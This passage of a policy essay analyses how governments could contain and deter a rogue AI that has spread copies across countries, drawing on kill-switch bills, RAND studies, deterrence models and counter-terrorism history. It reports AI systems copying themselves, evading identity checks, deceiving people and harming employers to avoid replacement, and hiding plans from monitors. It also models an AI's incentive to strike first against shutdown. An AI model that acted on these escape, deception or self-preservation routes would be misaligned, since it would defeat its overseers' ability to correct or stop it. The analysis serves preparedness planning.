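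The US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 (Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A bill introduced in July would create a power designed for emergencies, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Secretary could issue the order after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). A developer that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would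 require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

A developer's off switch works only on computers the developer controls. It could have stopped the agents of 2026, but it would not stop a copy on a rented server in Singapore.

An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let British ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency (ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*). In September the government rejected calls for such a power, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026)). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). That is a reasonable objection to banning a foreign chatbot, but a poor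 one to a power to remove rogue copies. Every country with a copy has to remove its own, and without it Britain might be unable to do its share.

In October British ministers proposed broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). They also proposed sharing information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the example above, Britain could then share information with Ireland but not with Singapore or Brazil.

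China has shown that it can restrict an AI agent quickly at home. In early 2026, its regulators limited the use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). But those users had installed the agent themselves and could remove it when told to.

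### What cloud providers can see and do

Cloud providers don't have to wait for these governments, because their terms of service usually let them suspend a customer who is attacking others. They also run the systems that control access to their machines and log activity on them, as the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) explains.

A few American companies hold much of this power. Amazon has 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent, an MP told the House of Commons in March (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026). The US government could ask those two companies to stop a program in London that British ministers had no power to stop. Under a 2018 law, the United States can also make American companies hand over data they hold abroad, according to the House of Lords Library. The law could help investigators obtain logs,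 but it does not let them shut anything down. Other governments might object to American officials deciding which hospitals or banks in their countries to disconnect.

A provider can generally see how much computing power a customer uses, where the traffic goes and who pays, but it often cannot read the customer's encrypted files. From that information alone, a busy AI start-up might look much like a rogue AI, so providers would need technical details from the rogue AI's developer to tell them apart. Governments know even less. No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*.

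A provider that is unsure whether a program is a rogue AI could freeze it instead of deleting it. Freezing preserves the evidence and lets an innocent customer resume work within hours. Governments could agree in advance to let providers freeze programs for, say, 48 hours while the host state reviews the case.

### If one copy in a hundred survives

Suppose there are 100 copies of the AI, and the operation removes each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of removing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the operation would have to remove each copy with a probability of about 0.9999. If one copy survived and the number of copies doubled every day, there would be more than 100 again within a week.

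The real odds could be much better, because 100 copies are unlikely to be 100 separate targets. Large models need scarce hardware. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, is made up of 671 billion numbers, called parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill about 21 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can reduce this, and smaller models run on a laptop, but the most capable models would mostly need data centres.

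Copies may also share accounts, so there may be fewer targets than copies. If 100 copies use ten accounts, and closing an account removes every copy on it, closing those ten accounts removes all 100. OpenAI could stop all of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face because it was running them.

| Arrangement of the 100 copies | Chance that any survive | Average number of survivors | Survivors when the operation fails |
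|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate targets | 63% | 1 | Usually one or two |
| 10 accounts with 10 copies each | 10% | 1 | Usually 10 |
| 1 account with 100 copies | 1% | 1 | 100 |

The average number of survivors is the same in every row. When failures are correlated, complete success becomes more likely, but a failure leaves more copies running. Correlation can also make failure certain, as when a country with ten of the copies refuses to act.

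A second search would help a lot if it were independent of the first. Searching 100 separate targets twice would then leave only a 1 per cent chance that any copy survived, provided that none reproduced between searches. In practice, a provider that overlooks a copy the first time is likely to overlook it again.

### Whether a model could support itself

The number of copies would depend partly on whether a model could keep itself running on rented computers. It would have to open accounts, pay the bills and avoid attention. The evidence on whether a model could do this is indirect.

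RepliBench, a test suite published by Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2025, measured many of the necessary skills separately. The best models could often rent computing power and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Those results are badly out of date. In 2026 Palisade's models copied themselves between deliberately weakened machines, and Mythos 5 got around an identity check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the Hugging Face break-in as "unauthorized resource acquisition". The break-in is a relevant warning sign, but the agents that carried it out ran on computers OpenAI was paying for.

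No developer or research group appears to have published a test in which a model kept itself running on rented computers for weeks with money it had obtained. Cost would be a serious obstacle. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, running one copy costs about $14,400 a month, and running 100 copies on separate servers costs about $1.4 million. An AI could avoid the bill by using stolen accounts, at least until their owners noticed. Models have improved so much since RepliBench that governments should plan for one that can keep itself running this way.

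### Three measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, considers what the United States might do alone if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that could work globally and at short notice.

The most destructive is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which comes from detonating a nuclear warhead in space and can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer lists four assumptions behind the plan. The pulse would have to disable the computers that matter, although ordinary buildings weaken it and data centres may be especially well shielded. The United States would need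 enough suitable warheads. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who would probably lose much of their electricity. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because banks, emergency services and industrial plants depend on it. Vermeer examined three ways to do it:

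- **Routing.** The United States would need control of nearly all the large networks that carry traffic between countries, most of which are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find other routes.
- **The address directory.** Twelve organisations run the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the directory an easier target, but an AI could use the numbers directly.
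- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third possibility is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Both are speculative. Such a program could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control. It would also have to enter machines in other countries, which raises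 the same legal problem as any other remote operation abroad.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, though AI tools look somewhat more promising than the others. The paper leaves out cutting power to particular data centres because that would not have global reach, so this conclusion applies to what one country could do alone. Vermeer argues that governments could respond locally and do much less damage if they had planned together beforehand.

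### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

RAND has also tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

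In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for conflict over places such as Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

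In all four runs, players said a back channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis. They also doubted that the US government could shut down the right machines. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks officials would need to coordinate a response.

Every participant played an American official, so the exercise could not show whether China would have helped. The exercise also began after the AI had spread very widely, and an operation against only a few copies might have gone much better.

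*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with timing. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France worked through a scenario in which criminals were misusing a powerful model. The officials needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

### Where response plans place other countries

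Published plans for a loss of control give little detail about working with foreign governments. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report divides its recommendations into detection, escalation and containment. It puts international coordination under escalation, and its containment advice mainly covers developers' preparations, research and security. Leaving foreign governments out of containment is odd, because their help would matter most in containing copies abroad.

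Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, Class 1 measures restrict computing or communications more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Governments should move up a class only when the expected harm from the AI is at least comparable to the damage the measures would do. Gruetzemacher places a coordinated international response to a hostile AI in Class 1, and cross-border shutdowns in response to an accidental loss of control in Class 2.

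This ranking makes sense for deciding how much damage to accept, but not for deciding when to call another government. Removing three small copies in three countries would need only minor measures, but it would require foreign help from the first hour. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that one of the framework's most significant limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination.

Zhang and colleagues adapt China's four phases of emergency management: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Cloud providers would watch for signs of a rogue AI copying itself and cut off its access to hardware. Companies would restrict dangerous models and report to regulators. The paper is mostly about prevention, which the researchers compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

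| Work | Place of international coordination |
|---|---|
| Vermeer | Before a crisis, so that countries can act locally |
| Smith and colleagues | A back channel to China set up beforehand, for use once a rogue AI appears |
| Somani and colleagues | During escalation |
| Gruetzemacher | Class 1 for a hostile AI, Class 2 for an accident |
| Zhang and colleagues | No step in the four phases |

Vermeer's answer is the most convincing, because almost every later step depends on somebody abroad. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency coordinate emergency containment. If copies were running in three countries, somebody would also have to coordinate their agencies. The governments could choose a lead country in advance. The developer's home state would be the most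 natural choice, since its officials could most easily obtain the original model and the logs. The governments would also need a substitute in case the home state was hiding something.

### Deciding when it is over

Containment would have to stay in place until the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher warns that if it were relaxed too early, surviving copies could begin running again and the response would have to start over.

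WHO normally declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. An AI has no such limit, and a copy could sit in a forgotten backup for years, so officials could never be certain that they had found every copy. Before reopening, they could still require that every known copy be gone, that the owners of affected systems repair the flaws the AI had used, and that several weeks pass without activity resembling the AI's. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" while technicians check them.

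Each extra week of closed data centres would be expensive, and a country with a large cloud industry might lose more than a country where the AI had attacked hospitals. The government of the country with the cloud industry would probably want to end the emergency sooner, so the participants should agree on the conditions for ending it before they know which of them will lose the most.

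## Deterring an adversary that cannot be jailed

Removing a rogue AI from several countries at once is so difficult that governments would gain a lot from discouraging attacks. They can threaten to retaliate (deterrence by punishment) or make an attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). Pirates and hackers fear prison, but an AI cannot be jailed and may have nothing else to lose.

### When an attack pays

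Suppose that an actor is deciding whether to attack. Let *q* be the chance that somebody stops the attack, *B* the gain if it succeeds, *C* the penalty if it fails, and *R* the value of holding back. The actor attacks when

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qC* > *R*

Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 20 and *R* = 2. If *q* is 0.2, attacking is worth 8 − 4 = 4, which is more than the 2 from holding back, so the actor does better by attacking. If *q* is 0.4, attacking is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the actor does better by holding back. Attacking stops being the better choice once *q* reaches (*B* − *R*)/(*B* + *C*).

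| Penalty (*C*) | Value of holding back (*R*) | Chance of stopping the attack needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 80% |
| 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 20 | 6 | 13% |

If attackers face no penalty, defenders have to stop more than 80 per cent of attacks to deter them. Raising the value of holding back from 2 to 6 lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. Offering an adversary more for holding back can therefore partly substitute for threatening it, which matters if the adversary is hard to punish.

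### Terrorists who seemed impossible to deter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars thought that deterrence would not work on terrorists. A 2002 RAND study called it "both too limiting and too naïve", and the White House focused on defence and pre-emptive action, according to *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*. Sceptics argued that terrorists were irrational, were willing to die, and had no fixed location against which a government could retaliate.

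*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) disputed all three arguments. Terrorist groups usually choose tactics that advance their aims, and deterrence requires only that they give some weight to what they could gain or lose. A suicide bomber may not fear death, but a large attack also needs financiers, suppliers and sometimes a friendly government, and these often have more to lose.

It also helps to threaten people early. Suppose a plot has five stages and the police have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it at each one. Someone who joins at the start faces a 41 per cent chance of failure (1 − 0.9⁵). If the gain from success is 10 and the penalty for failure is 20, joining is worth about −2.3 on average. At the last stage the risk is only 10 per cent, and going ahead is worth 7. The same threat might therefore deter someone from renting a flat for the plotters but not deter the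 bomber on the day of the attack.

Governments can also threaten a group's political goals, which its most committed members may value more than their lives. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel group in the southern Philippines, let foreign militants linked to al-Qaeda train in its camps. The Philippine army overran the group's main base in 2000, but it kept fighting. After September 2001 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation and withhold $30 million in aid from its region. The Philippine government was willing to negotiate over autonomy, which the MILF wanted much more than a global holy war. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the army intelligence about other militants.

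Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In 2002 an operation involving about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of its leaders survived, moved to another island and resumed bombing.

The comparison is suggestive, but the groups wanted different things. Abu Sayyaf lived mainly off ransoms, so a government had less to offer it. The MILF also did not change course completely. In October 2003, almost a year after its promise, the American ambassador was still warning it to cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah.

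Trager and Zagorcheva also cited a 1996 agreement between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah to limit whom they would attack, and thought it had generally worked. But war broke out in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared. They had warned that a group may hold back only while it prepares a larger attack.

### Harder targets and missing leaders

Denial can work on an adversary that fears nothing, because even a fanatic gains little from a failed attack. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from 27 in 1972 to one in 1973, according to the economist William Landes. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors had reduced hijackings worldwide, but that terrorists had partly switched to other kinds of attack. Pirates off Somalia similarly looked for ships without guards.

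Trager and Zagorcheva see some success even when terrorists respond to better security by switching targets. In 1998, al-Qaeda killed more than 200 people by bombing the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which it chose partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. If al-Qaeda most wanted to hit the better-protected buildings, security reduced what it could gain, though it did not prevent the deaths.

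Researchers disagree about whether killing or capturing terrorist leaders weakens their groups. In a 2009 study of 298 cases between 1945 and 2004, Jenna Jordan found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than others. In a 2012 study of 207 groups, Bryan Price found that those that had lost a leader ended sooner. The same year, Patrick Johnston compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, which is a fairer test because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. He found that after a successful attempt, governments were more likely to win and violence fell.

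Johnston's result probably comes more from disruption than from fear, since a new leader needs time to gain experience and loyalty. An identical copy could replace a deleted AI immediately.

### What an AI could lose

The threat of deletion deters an AI only if deletion would prevent it from achieving something. If 100 copies share a goal, deleting one leaves 99 to pursue it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Governments would then have to threaten the whole group, and the threat would be weak if the AI expected some copies to survive.

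*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and confinement may not deter them. Developers could try to build such values in, but an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence may make no sense against a powerful, self-preserving AI outside human control. That is plausible once the AI has secured its own computers and energy. Until then, such an AI has something to lose, because it depends on hardware that governments can reach.

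### Whether an AI would believe the threat

A model can understand a written threat, since developers train models on huge amounts of text about laws and punishments, but it may not believe the threat applies to it. Some of the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 mistook those systems for part of an exercise, and a model could mistake a real warning for part of a test in the same way.

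There is some evidence that models act to avoid being replaced. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from December 2024 in which models deceived people to avoid replacement or retraining. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. Models from every company sometimes harmed their employer when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. They did this less often when told not to, but did not stop. One model misbehaved much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested.

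The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other options, so these results provide little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 were trying to complete tasks, not to avoid replacement.

*Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares AI incidents with theories of human crime, finds no case in which an AI held back because it expected a penalty. Some agents that recognised a rule obeyed it, while others broke it anyway. Teaching a model to follow rules may therefore prevent some harm even if threatening it with penalties does not.

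Developers penalise models mostly during training, by adjusting them to make unwanted behaviour less likely. *Deviant Machines* warns that this may teach a model to evade detection. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing about a forbidden plan, it may stop writing about the plan but still carry it out. The remedy is to monitor models using signals that are not also used to penalise them.

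Heavier penalties can also weaken monitoring. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI that solves problems and another that audits it at a cost. A stronger penalty deters the solver but gives the auditor less reason to check. In the earlier example, a penalty of 20 deters an attack if *q* is 0.3, because attacking is worth only 1. If raising the penalty to 30 led auditors to check less and *q* fell to 0.15, attacking would be worth 4 and the penalty would no longer deter it.

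### Threats that invite a first strike

Trager and Zagorcheva stress that every threat implies an offer to leave the adversary alone if it complies. During the Cold War, extra nuclear weapons could make that offer less believable and give the other side a reason to strike first. An AI that expects people to shut it down whatever it does has a similar reason to strike first.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that an AI's incentive to confront humans depends on how much it values the future. Suppose an AI gains one unit a day and values each day 1 per cent less than the day before. Its future is worth 100 units. A 1 per cent daily risk of shutdown cuts that to about 50, so removing the risk is worth about 50 units. If the AI instead values each day half as much as the day before, its future is worth about two units with or without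 the risk, and it has almost nothing to gain from confrontation. People who suspected they faced a patient, hostile AI would try to shut it down first, which would give it more reason to act early.

Threatening to delete an AI if it attacks raises *C*, but planning to delete it anyway lowers *R*. If *R* falls from 6 to 2 and the AI fears no further penalty, defenders must again stop 80 per cent of attacks instead of 40. Governments should therefore make clear what an AI could do to avoid deletion. They may not want to offer anything to a system that has already hurt people.

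### Putting the AI on trial

In 2015 Swiss police seized an AI called Random Darknet Shopper. An art project had given it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market, and it had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the drugs.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case to ask whether the law should punish an AI itself. They focus on "Hard AI Crimes", in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but prosecutors cannot identify anyone who is criminally to blame. Much of what a rogue AI might do would fit this description.

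A court could order the AI's deactivation or reprogramming, or impose penalties on the companies that made or used it. Abbott and Sarch think this could deter some harm and express society's condemnation. An AI has no guilty mind in the ordinary sense, but neither does a company, and companies can already be convicted because the law attributes their employees' intentions to them or creates offences that require no intention.

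*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) set out three ways to assign guilt. A court can treat the AI as a tool of the person who used it, hold a programmer or user responsible for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, or convict the AI directly. Hallevy saw no reason to exempt an AI from criminal liability if it met every element of an offence.

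Abbott and Sarch ultimately oppose punishing AI because it would require radical changes to the law and could confuse people about what guilt means. It could also hurt innocent people connected with the AI and might lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

In most cases, governments have little reason to put an AI on trial. They can switch off a dangerous program without convicting it, and a conviction would deter other AIs only if they cared about the penalty. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses the public desire to punish AI. A trial might satisfy that desire, but it could also let a developer blame its product.

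### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument starts from a simple game-theory model and concerns future systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically and are powerful enough to threaten people but not certain to defeat them.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
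| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

An attack here means trying to disable the other side permanently. Humans and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a payoff of 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A legal penalty does not help, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down or reprogram it.

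Salib and Goldstein also think that a bare right not to be deleted would fail. Honouring it would burden humans, so an AI would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. A contract benefits both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, an AI would gain more from 1,667 exchanges than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Courts could enforce these small bargains, though they could never enforce a promise not to go to war.

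Trading with an AI would raise *R*, and letting it own property would raise *C* because courts could then fine it. In the first example, if *R* rises from 2 to 6 and *C* from zero to 20, deterrence requires a 13 per cent chance of stopping an attack, down from 80 per cent.

However, this calculation depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that valued later exchanges less would generally just need more of them, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still worth more. The effect is the same if there is a 0.1 per cent risk before each new exchange that humans will cancel the AI's rights. An AI that trades thousands of times a day might discount each exchange much less, but a patient AI also has the most to gain from removing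 any risk of shutdown.

One objection is that an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also argue that a very capable AI could still gain by leaving less valuable work to humans, much as a surgeon might hire a typist even if the surgeon types faster. They accept that this could fail if humans and the AI competed for a scarce resource that humans need to live, such as energy.

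Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Even in Salib and Goldstein's final model, mutual attack remains a stable outcome if each side expects the other to attack.

They also address the worry that humans could not take the rights back. They expect that after a disaster people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and that the rights would not stop them. But a peaceful AI could then lose everything because of what another AI had done, so it would have less reason to trust the bargain.

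Much cheaper measures can also make holding back more attractive to an AI. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models after retiring them, partly because of the tests in which models had acted to avoid being replaced. Nobody knows whether this changes any model's behaviour, but it costs little and gives the models no new power.

### Deterring the people around the AI

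Companies and their managers do value money and freedom, so threats against them are more likely to work. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $20 million of harm. If victims win compensation in only three cases out of ten, the measure reduces the developer's expected damages by only $6 million, so the developer saves money by skipping it. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by ten-thirds. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for harm from advanced AI, along with strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

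Courts cannot collect more in damages than a company can pay, so a developer worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $50 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers have their own reasons to demand precautions, but no insurer could cover the worst cases.

If a company needed a licence to train or run its most capable models, a regulator could suspend the licence when the company failed a security inspection, before anybody got hurt. This applies the lesson about threatening plotters early, when a smaller penalty is enough. A threat to close a leading AI company permanently might not be believable, since its government may depend on its technology. Threatening to suspend one model for a few weeks is more credible, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed.

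Punishment must not make hiding an incident cheaper for a company than reporting it. Suppose outsiders would discover only one in five concealed incidents. If the fine for a promptly reported incident is $10 million, the fine for a concealed one must be more than $50 million, or concealment will be cheaper on average.

Criminal law is most useful against people who knowingly help a rogue AI, because it could make helpers hard to find even though the AI itself might not fear punishment. Suppose an AI offers somebody $1,000 to pass an identity check, and that person would pay $50,000 to avoid the likely prison sentence. A 2 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to offset the payment.

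A rogue AI could also deceive people into helping it. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out machines, and pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. The threat of prison does not deter someone who believes such a story. Governments would be more effective if they required cloud companies and payment services to check their customers, and fined those that did not.

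## States that cannot or will not take part

Rules that make cloud companies check their customers do little good if a rogue AI can rent servers in a country without such rules. Earlier campaigns against stateless threats also had to deal with governments that were too weak to help or did not want to.

### Tasks that need everyone

In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett divides international tasks by whose effort decides the result. In a weakest-link task, such as eradicating a disease, one country's failure can undo the work of all the others. In a best-shot task, one capable country can do the job for everyone, as when Americans developed the polio vaccines for their own use and the rest of the world adopted them. In a summation task, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, only the total matters, so a small country's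 absence makes little difference.

A response to rogue AI would include tasks of all three kinds.

| Kind of task | Example from rogue AI | If one small country does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Deleting every copy | The AI can spread again from there |
| Best shot | Building a tool that detects the AI | The tool still works elsewhere |
| Summation | Repairing computers that the AI could break into | The AI has slightly more targets |

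Best-shot tasks are usually the easiest to get done, because a country will pay for the whole job if its own benefit exceeds the cost. The United States would probably build a detection tool even if nobody else contributed.

Some tasks fall between these types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), whose examples include controlling computer viruses, describes "weaker-link" tasks, in which the smallest contribution matters most but extra effort elsewhere still helps. Containing a rogue AI fits this description well. If one country leaves copies of the AI running, other countries can still limit the damage by protecting their own networks.

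### How many states matter

Suppose 190 states promise to delete any copies of a rogue AI on their territory, and each keeps its promise with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 2 per cent. If only ten states need to keep the promise, the chance is about 82 per cent.

| States that matter | Chance that all comply | Average number that fail |
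|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 32 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 190 | 2% | 3.8 |

The smaller numbers are more realistic for the most capable models. Kyle Chan writes in the Brookings essays that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Oxford University researchers had found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries.

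Openly available models increase the number of states that matter, because the smaller models run on a laptop. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the essays, argues that AI is spreading faster than any previous strategic technology. An AI might also split itself across many ordinary machines. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider this feasible, though they acknowledge that slow connections between the machines would hamper it. The number of states that matter is probably in the tens for now, but it will rise as small models become more capable.

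The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an AI that can plan, unlike smallpox, might look for the country least able or willing to remove it. Even four unreliable states out of 190 could therefore be enough for it to survive.

### Help for states that could not act alone

Smallpox was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year in 1967, when WHO intensified its campaign to eradicate it. All the rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, but some poor ones could not do so without help. According to Barrett, the countries where smallpox remained paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it there, and foreign assistance came to about $98 million.

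Eradicating smallpox saved the United States an estimated $150 million a year in vaccination costs. One year of those savings would have covered all the foreign assistance to the campaign. Even so, voluntary contributions were small, and the campaign nearly failed. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

Aid worked because nearly every government wanted smallpox gone, but it also required access. The task force suggests that eradication may have been possible only because Sudan's long civil war had paused. Technicians trying to remove an AI from a data centre in a war zone could have the same difficulty getting in.

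The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, needed the support of governments that cared less about the problem. Under amendments agreed in 1990, rich countries, which had the most to gain, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Almost every country joined. Members of a similar agreement on AI could pay for emergency teams and monitoring in poorer countries and restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refused to take part.

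In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's later book, Anomaly (2009) notes that failed states can be the weak links in such efforts. That gives richer countries a selfish reason to help stabilize them.

### Pressure on states that refused

When a state deliberately gives an offender a safe haven, more money or training will not solve the problem. Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden in May 1996 under pressure from the United States and others, but he moved to Afghanistan. In October 1999 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban that froze their funds abroad and grounded their international flights, and it added an arms embargo in December 2000. The Taliban still refused to give him up, and al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001.

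The Taliban had little to lose from sanctions, because only three governments recognised them and they had few assets abroad. Libya was more vulnerable because it exported oil and wanted normal trade. The Council imposed sanctions on it in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and in April 1999 Libya handed over two suspects for trial. A country with large data centres would be more like Libya, since it would need imported chips and foreign customers. But Libya took seven years to hand over the suspects, and an AI could do enormous damage in that time.

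Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so the United States has charged Russian hackers in their absence, imposed sanctions on them and offered rewards. In December 2019 it took all three steps against Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of a gang called Evil Corp. Five years later, nobody had arrested him. The sanctions did make it legally risky for victims to pay the gang, which responded by changing the names of its ransomware and using other gangs' tools.

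Charges work better when a suspect travels, which an AI does not need to do. Police in the Maldives detained the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Russia itself arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang in January 2022 at Washington's request, but that cooperation collapsed soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

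### Force without the host's consent

Some governments go further and claim a right to use force inside the haven. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based in another country may strike the group there without the host government's consent if that government is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks. Supporters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

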